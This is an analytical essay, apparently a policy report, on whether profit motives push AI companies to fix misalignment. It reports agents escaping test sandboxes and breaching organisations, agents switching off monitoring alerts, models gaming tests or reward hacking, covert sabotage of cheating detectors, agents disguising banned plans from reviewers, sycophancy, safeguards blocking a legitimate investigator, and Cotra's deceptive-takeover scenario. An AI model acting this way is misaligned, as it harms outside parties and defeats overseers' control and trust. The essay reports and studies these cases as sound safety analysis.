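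So the market evidence before the launch favoured the faulty behaviour. OpenAI reversed course after two days of watching early use, user feedback and internal signals, and it does not mention cancelled subscriptions in its account. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good, which would give customers' immediate approval less weight than before. This is OpenAI's own early account, but a company has little reason to invent having overruled its own experts.

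### Do people prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether GPT-4o was a special case by giving 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and statements about things people had done or planned to do. The models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models took their side 51% of the time.

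The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality.

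An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. This weakens the argument that profit will pay for a fix, because buyers can't avoid a fault they mistake for fairness. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

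However, the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rate a chatbot that scolds them below one that flatters them, but they might rate a tactful, honest one above both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and nobody had to pay for anything. A developer that replaced flattery with disapproval would probably lose some goodwill, but the experiments don't show what it would lose by making its chatbot tactful and honest instead.

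Business customers may also judge differently because, like the law firm with the faulty contract, they tend to discover bad work eventually. The people in these experiments did not find out, since someone who doesn't apologise to a friend may never learn that the chatbot gave bad advice.

### The customers who wanted it back

The strongest market signal about GPT-4o came in August 2025, when users protested after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post that called the change a bait-and-switch and drew 10,000 upvotes. The user who wrote it said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. By comparison,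 OpenAI had taken about three days to start withdrawing the April update.

These customers weren't asking for the April version, and the warmth they missed isn't in itself a fault. But as Techzine noted, many of them had become attached to a style that OpenAI had called overly flattering, and their money helped to bring it back.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it. The company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model (Small 2026, Entrepreneur). The 0.1% suggests that few customers wanted this particular model once better ones were available, so demand didn't force OpenAI to keep it. The pressure to drop it came from bereaved families and their lawyers, not from customers.

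### Agents that broke out of their tests

The incidents of 2026 differed from earlier ones in that they mostly harmed people who were not customers. In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

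The incident resembles reward hacking. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked another company's servers mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, though, so one could call this poor containment rather than misalignment.

An earlier case in Australia is harder to explain as poor containment alone. In June, during training, OpenAI asked an experimental model a routine research question about how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the model couldn't find the figure, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. OpenAI said the model did not reach patients' records. Nobody had asked it to break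 into anything, and a person given the same task would have reported that the number wasn't available.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

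*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the evaluation continue. Halting it then would surely have cost less than what followed, so the company had an incentive to prevent the accident but did not act on it in time. A court is now considering, among other questions, whether this was due to commercial haste or ordinary carelessness.

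### What the companies gave up

Most of the immediate commercial damage was lost time. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it suspended training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until it had stricter safeguards. This is a serious restriction for a company that sells agents.

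In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside testing of its models' hacking skills, paused its riskier training for several weeks and moved engineers to security work. Moving the engineers left other projects short-handed, which Anthropic's 6% figure for safety computing doesn't reflect.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest case in the record for the optimists, because the company found the fault before any customer did and gave up a release over it. In April 2025 OpenAI had followed user data over its own testers' objections, but this time internal tests were enough to stop the launch.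 However, this is a single case, and OpenAI was already under investigation, so it can't show what the company would have done without that scrutiny.

The victims got much less. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and a full record of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, so $100 million is less than one day's revenue.

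Fixing the problem could also lose AI companies business. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it first turned to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the job with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The safeguards sent a customer with an urgent, legitimate need to a competitor. Stricter safeguards after the summer's incidents could easily lead to more such cases.

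### Did the customers leave?

OpenAI's sales did not suffer at first in the months after July, although they should have if buyers punish misalignment. Its revenue rose about 50% in the third quarter, which covers the attack on Hugging Face and the apology to Australia. Sales surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said annualised revenue was close to $50 billion by the end of September, after growth in the business that sells to companies had doubled. Annualised revenue here means active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage.

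The growth in sales to companies is hard to reconcile with the argument from profit. If that argument is right, companies should be the buyers most careful about misbehaving agents, because they have customer records, software and lawyers. Yet they bought more from OpenAI in the same quarter that its agents broke into another company.

Growth then stopped, and annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. The $50 billion figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* could not verify it, though a Reuters source had given the same figure for September. These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because in late September Axios had reported annualised revenue of nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. Friar's later statement is hard to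 reconcile with the Axios figure.

The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall mostly on the lacklustre reception of GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and did not mention the incidents. The safety problems may still have contributed by slowing the release of better models, in which case the loss came from delay rather than from customers punishing OpenAI. If the target was about $62 billion, the shortfall is roughly $1 billion a month. Delay would have cost that much only if the pauses and the shelved model explained the whole shortfall, and they probably explain much less.

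Investors seemed no more troubled than customers. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, but it still raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some investors had become worried, but about its finances, including about $750 billion in commitments to buy computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, with misaligned behaviour first on its list of risks. Its shares fell below the listing price at one point but were 45% above it by December.

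Customers had good reasons to stay. The failures happened in tests and training, so hardly any customers had seen an agent misbehave in this way with their own files. They also had no obviously better alternative. After California sued, OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. That is a rather weak defence, but it describes the market accurately, since a business that left OpenAI in protest would probably have moved to Anthropic, which had break-ins of its own.

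Five months may also be too short for a fair test. Large firms sign long contracts, and a cautious buyer may limit what its agents can do instead of cancelling. Sales figures wouldn't show either response until renewal, so a slower reaction in 2027 is still possible.

### Regulators and courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents on the incidents and on safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing material, and planned to question their top executives. It had not said whether it had found any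 breach of the law.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. OpenAI replied that it takes misalignment seriously and has been open about the problem. No court has ruled on the case.

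The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial amount for a company of this size. Even a million violations would come to $5 billion, or half of one quarter's revenue. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the risky practices and to change how it works, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those demands could hurt far more, because a court order on testing would apply to every future model and OpenAI couldn't treat it as a running expense.

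Chatbot flattery has also led to lawsuits. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. They complained that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. The suits came about a year and a half after the GPT-4o update, and in the meantime users had asked for the model back.

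Much of consumer law punishes companies for not doing what they promise, which is presumably why the FTC asked for marketing material. A company can avoid that punishment by promising less instead of becoming safer. Bonta's nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the conduct itself, but it is a less familiar use of the law, and he may lose.

The record therefore supports a weaker version of the optimists' premise. AI companies do lose money and time when outsiders can see their systems misbehave. But these losses mostly came after the damage, and they resulted from action by the companies' own staff, regulators and courts. Buyers added little measurable pressure, and when the misbehaviour was flattery, some of them pushed to keep it.

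### Why one company cannot hold back alone

The pauses of August and September were voluntary, short and partial. A company that wanted to slow down for longer would face the problem in the race models, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic had already adopted a similar rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures, had included a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

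The change is defensible, since a lone pause does little good if rivals carry on, and a pledge that nobody expects the company to keep means little. But the new condition releases the company from pausing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and the company decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Anthropic still paused some of its training that August, but without the pledge outsiders can't count on such restraint.

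In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that AI might soon be able to coordinate large numbers of agents across the internet. The essay set out three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies would coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

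Both companies thus took the step that is easiest to take alone. Letting evaluators in causes some inconvenience and embarrassment, whereas a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't. If Anthropic had thought customers would reward a slower and safer company, it would not have needed to ask its rivals to slow down too. A more cynical reading is that a general slowdown suits a company that already leads the market for coding tools and is about to go public. That may be partly right, but in the essay the head of a company that sells itself on safety still in effect admits that competition will not produce the pace he thinks is safe.

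Outsiders could respond to these failures only because somebody detected them. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, and OpenAI and Anthropic found others when they reviewed their own records. Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, a larger share of misbehaviour will go undetected, and a company pays nothing for a failure that nobody has found.

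## Does work on profitable tuning help with catastrophic misalignment?

Companies mostly fix misbehaviour that somebody has seen. That work could still reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment if its methods, tools and skills also help with failures nobody has seen yet. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, argued in 2023 that early RLHF research was worth doing largely for this reason.

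He never thought RLHF alone would be enough. People judge the consequences of actions poorly, and a model might behave well until it was strong enough to stop obeying, then do damage before anyone could correct it. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would start fixing them.

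### The case for solving easy problems first

Christiano's main argument is that researchers need a basic method before they can learn how it fails. Few people will work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or observed the flaw. Building the method also tests claims that argument alone can't settle. For example, he thought it was a completely open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, and that existing arguments could justify a probability of 50% but not 90%.

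He also argued that harder proposals use the same parts as RLHF. In debate, the human judge's verdicts have to be turned into a training signal. In recursive reward modelling, people rate a model's work with help from other models trained in the same way. Both methods need a system that learns a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, and RLHF provides one.

The remaining argument is that working on useful problems builds skill. Some researchers dismiss alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought that engineers could build complicated systems in small steps, but that a community that avoided every useful problem would never learn how.

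These arguments depend on timing. Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. The best argument he knew against the value of the early work was that people could have waited until models were large enough. The work did produce shared parts, but for several years there was little to use them for.

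He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He was tentatively in favour of ordinary improvements, such as better feedback, but was most excited about work that does one of the following:

- makes a model reliable in situations that developers can't train on, or where even very rare failures matter;
- gets more correct answers to questions that people can't easily judge, when nothing else would reveal a mistake during training;
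- fixes cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else;
- produces small laboratory versions of the failures that could eventually be fatal.

A company selling to law firms would pay for the second kind, and probably for some of the third. The first deals with failures most customers never encounter, and the fourth means building model organisms, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. Making a chatbot more pleasant isn't on the list. So even RLHF's best-known defender doesn't claim that a large tuning budget will provide much protection unless the company spends it on the right problems.

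### How tuning can hide a failure

Alignment researcher John Wentworth objects in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that training on human ratings makes dangerous problems harder to find. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives, so researchers should concentrate on cases where the process fails.

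He compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. If the bonus goes to whoever has the fewest messages, silent failures will spread even if nobody plans it.

Ajeya Cotra gives the longer version in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company called Magma that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, until it can do scientific research by itself. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

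1. Training pushes Alex towards whatever its raters score highly.
2. Raters make systematic mistakes, so a false or manipulative answer sometimes scores better than an honest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun.
3. Alex becomes capable enough to understand that it is in training, and to predict what its raters will miss. Magma encourages this, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful.
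4. The highest-scoring strategy is then to look safe at all times and to deceive people when it pays. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. When Magma catches Alex misbehaving, it penalises the behaviour, and Alex learns to avoid what Magma can catch. If Magma hires more careful raters, the reward goes to whatever fools careful raters. If it stages temptations, the reward goes to recognising which temptations are staged.
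6. Magma deploys many copies of Alex on work that people can't follow. Looking safe no longer earns the most reward, and taking control of the rewards might.

Profit becomes relevant at step 5. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove most of the faults that would stop Magma from selling Alex, such as prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm and accidental deletion of a customer's code. Alex would then pass Magma's tests, and Magma could believe in good faith that releasing it was responsible.

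Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race, take only basic precautions against it, and can produce such a powerful model with human feedback. She makes these assumptions for clarity and doesn't claim they are true. Step 4 is the most disputable. Some people have told her that honesty may be a simpler strategy than deception, so training may settle on it even if it scores slightly worse. She wasn't persuaded, because honesty can at best score as well as deception, and only if the training contains no situation where Alex could see that deceiving people would raise its score.

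Wentworth adds a failure that involves no deception. Someone asks a model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, and it does. Nobody asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, so the model never mentions that it could. Leaded petrol was a real case of the same kind. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have needed decades and a large scale to show the harm. Ratings can't correct this kind of failure, because the raters don't think to ask about the harm either.

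### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that RLHF can produce behaviour that looks fine but isn't, and replied that researchers can study this deliberately. They can compare models trained with and without RLHF, or train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. Suppose novices approve 95 of a model's 100 programs and experts approve only 70. The 25-program gap measures how far the model has learned to please novices instead of writing good code. If developers change the training and the gap shrinks, they have learned something about supervising models that are better than experts.

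He also expected weak models that evade weak overseers to resemble strong models that evade strong ones, because the motive is the same. He doubted that leaving superficial problems unfixed would force companies to find deeper fixes, because without RLHF they would use cruder methods that also hide problems.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay made the related argument that each improvement extends the range of difficulty in which trial and error works, and that early research may allow it to handle moderately hard cases. Wentworth answered that this middle range is tiny, and that companies will train away the problems customers notice whether or not any alignment researcher works on RLHF. Wentworth agrees with the optimists that companies will pay to fix everything RLHF can fix, but thinks the remaining problems are the ones that kill people.

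Nobody in this exchange had much data. Since then, several experiments have shown which problems ordinary training fixes and which it only hides.

### When a commercial fault has a dangerous side effect

The best evidence for Christiano's view comes from models that cheat on coding tasks, a fault that customers complain about. In Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, the model that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, and about 12% of the time it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

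The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterward, it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, where it had to use tools. This is a small version of what Cotra and Wentworth feared, since a company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. The result doesn't show that the model was hiding anything on purpose, because training on chats may simply have changed how it behaved in chats.

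Three remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed (inoculation prompting). A company would want all three, because they make a coding agent better or cost very little.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests why the last remedy works. Training changes a model more when the examples are further from what it would already do. If the instructions ask for bad behaviour, the bad examples are roughly what anyone would expect, so training changes the model's general character less. In these experiments, though, the unwanted trait occasionally appeared in normal use. The inoculated model may also have learned to show the trait only when something in the prompt triggers it.

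That would be a serious side effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares such behaviour to a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular input appears. It also cites work finding that training with a fixed prompt can make good traits depend on that prompt too. A company that used the method carelessly could remove the complaints and leave a model that still misbehaves when triggered.

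*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study of bad advice on narrow subjects, found a milder version of the same spread in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The difference from Anthropic's result may come from the models, the training, or OpenAI's strict definition of misalignment, which counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Both studies found that learning to cheat made models more likely to undermine the checks on them.

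Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly retrained it on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health cut it to 0.5%. But by the end of retraining, the model given only health examples was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The health examples seem to have suppressed the general misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code that caused it. Wang and colleagues warned that their results don't mean light training can fix every kind of misalignment.

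Their most useful result for the dispute about hidden failures is that looking inside a model gave a warning that questioning it did not. They trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. With health advice, misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were bad, and with code it took 75%. But a pattern inside the model that they had linked to a "toxic persona" became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

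The conditions were favourable because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and compared the model before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown goal in a model after months of training would be much harder. Even so, the work began with a problem that makes models worse products, and it produced a method that could help with problems that don't affect sales.

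### Training against covert behaviour

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on a more direct attempt to train the problem away. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, as a stand-in for scheming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments.

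Training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A company would be pleased with either result, and the improvement carried over to situations outside the training. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened this belief and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

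Even at the improved rate, o3 would act covertly 4,000 times in a million similar tasks. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke misbehaviour, but it could be higher if the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is checking.

Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, and by 2026 it was interfering with safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. It also finds that every model studied internally represented tests and real use differently, so a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

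Test awareness can bias results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences. A company whose model does something alarming in a test can therefore claim, sometimes correctly, that the model did so only because it knew the situation wasn't real.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some of this awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody gives to current models, so a model has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test. This would matter less if real tasks looked the same as the test tasks, because the model would then be equally suspicious of both. Businesses that already use agents for ordinary coding can supply realistic tests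 of that work, but they can't yet do the same for a model running a power station.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difficulty formally. Let $E$ stand for the way the evaluation is set up, and $Z$ for something the model can observe that is related to it, such as an oddly tidy file system. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on $Z$ and

$$I(Z;E) > 0$$

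where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The model may depend on $Z$ because it overfitted to quirks of the tests, which is an ordinary engineering fault. Or it may use $Z$ to pursue one aim in tests and another outside them. These two kinds of model behave identically inside the evaluation, so the results can't tell a developer which one it has.

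Good test results are weaker evidence against scheming if a schemer can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves otherwise. If a schemer recognises half of the tests, ten clean results in a row reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.01%. If it recognises 95% of them, ten clean results reduce it only to about 6%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that recognising one test doesn't change a schemer's chance of recognising another.

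### Agents that do the tuning

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published the strongest evidence yet that ordinary alignment faults are becoming cheap to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to research fixes for ten faults in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

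Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's ideas. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions in training. The program rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

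The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.91 on a test would have closed 82% of the gap. Each fault had between three and five tests, and the program combined them with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 57% and the geometric mean 40%. A method that made no progress on any one test scored zero.

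The best methods reduced all ten faults, closing from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For deception, they closed 82%. The gains also appeared on a test that the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the open-ended conversations that the researchers used as a final check. The low figure for sycophancy slightly weakens the case for relying on profit, because users often reward sycophancy, although it may only reflect the tests or the small model.

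Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they tried around 150 methods for a typical fault and kept the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But each agent's reasoning cost only about $4 an hour in computing, while the people earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips used for training.

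In a further test, the researchers used the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than a million human comparisons. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, which was sensible after the experiment with o3. But the agent was working to improve the same audit score that the researchers reported, and they measured only the ten faults.

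Wentworth could cite these results to argue that if a few agents can fix a visible fault in a weekend for the price of a laptop, companies will fix visible faults, and alignment researchers add little by helping. Christiano could reply that the agents relied on a decade of published work on human feedback. Removing the literature review lowered the score by almost nine points, though this was tested in only one run. Both could be right if the early research was valuable because it made the later work cheap.

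This method works only when the agent has a score to improve, and a new or rare failure has no score. Chen and colleagues said their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through heavy training on other tasks. They also expected slower progress on faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

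Some evidence suggests that automation can make progress on problems that customers don't raise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the company's agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a scalable oversight problem. Researchers can score such experiments when they know the right answers and withhold them from the weak supervisor. In the case that worries Christiano and Cotra, nobody would know the right answers.

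The agents' behavior gave some reason for caution. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and removed it. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitors could read their reasoning. If companies hand alignment work to stronger agents, they'll have to trust research produced by systems whose own alignment is in doubt.

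### What carries over

The tools are the part of profitable tuning most likely to carry over. Methods for collecting feedback, training on a reward, auditing behaviour and inspecting a model's internal patterns work the same way whether the target is rudeness or sabotage. Companies pay for these methods because they improve products, and researchers can then use them on problems that no customer pays to solve. Somebody still has to choose to do that, and Christiano's list is a reasonable guide to which problems to work on.

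Work on profitable tuning also produces test cases for safety research. The coding experiment started from a fault that annoys paying customers and ended with a model that sabotaged safety research, which researchers could then practise on. Such models are usually weaker than the ones people fear, and researchers often gave them their flaws on purpose. A method that fails on them will probably fail on a competent schemer, but a method that works on them may still fail on a schemer.

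Fixing a commercial fault also helps with a dangerous one when both have the same cause. Training that stops a model cheating also removes one route to sabotage, even if the company doesn't care about catastrophe. This is the best case of an alignment windfall in the evidence so far. We don't know how many dangerous traits share a cause with a commercial fault. Competent scheming might begin with the same habit of doing whatever scores well, and profitable tuning could then prevent some of it, but the same tuning will miss scheming that comes from long-term aims that never affect the product.

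The claim about skill is plausible, but no experiment measures it. People who have trained large models are surely better at building alignment methods than people who haven't, but the benefit shrinks as the basic skills become common. Cotra thought that human feedback had been a useful foundation for methods such as debate, but that by 2022 people focused on safety should no longer spend much time refining it on its own.

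Profitable tuning doesn't provide assurance about rare or hidden failures, because it makes a model behave better in situations that resemble its tests. Clean test results are good evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about how a model that can recognise a test will behave outside one. Making ordinary tuning cheaper or more thorough can't fix this. Inspecting the model's internals might help, as the 5% result suggests, but so far researchers have shown this mainly for faults they already knew about.

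Chen and colleagues propose filling part of the gap by training a system on the failures of earlier generations of models to forecast which new failures a model will develop. Developers could then build tests for those failures before they appeared. This is worth trying, but the system could learn only from failures that somebody had found.

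## Does profitable tuning draw people, money and attention away from catastrophic misalignment?

Tools built for profitable tuning help with hidden failures only if somebody has the time and chips to use them for that. Profitable tuning may crowd out research on catastrophic misalignment in several ways. Product work may take the staff and computing the research needs. Useful models may attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for the research. Companies may count ordinary product improvements as safety work, and researchers may drift towards topics that end up in the product. There is good evidence of competition for chips, though mostly from OpenAI, and some evidence that companies mislabel product work as safety work. The claims about faster development and researchers' choices rest mainly on expert judgement.

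### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no way to steer such a system or stop it going rogue. It promised the research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. The promise looked like evidence that a company would fund alignment research that no customer was asking for.

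Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to the promised amount. It received a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. A New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarises, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

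The promise was vague enough for OpenAI to argue that it hadn't yet broken it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and so owed the team 20. It could have provided five units a year, or one or two a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which schedule OpenAI meant. The 20 units would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing as the company grew, falling to 2% if its computing grew tenfold. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so its plans for the later years matter little.

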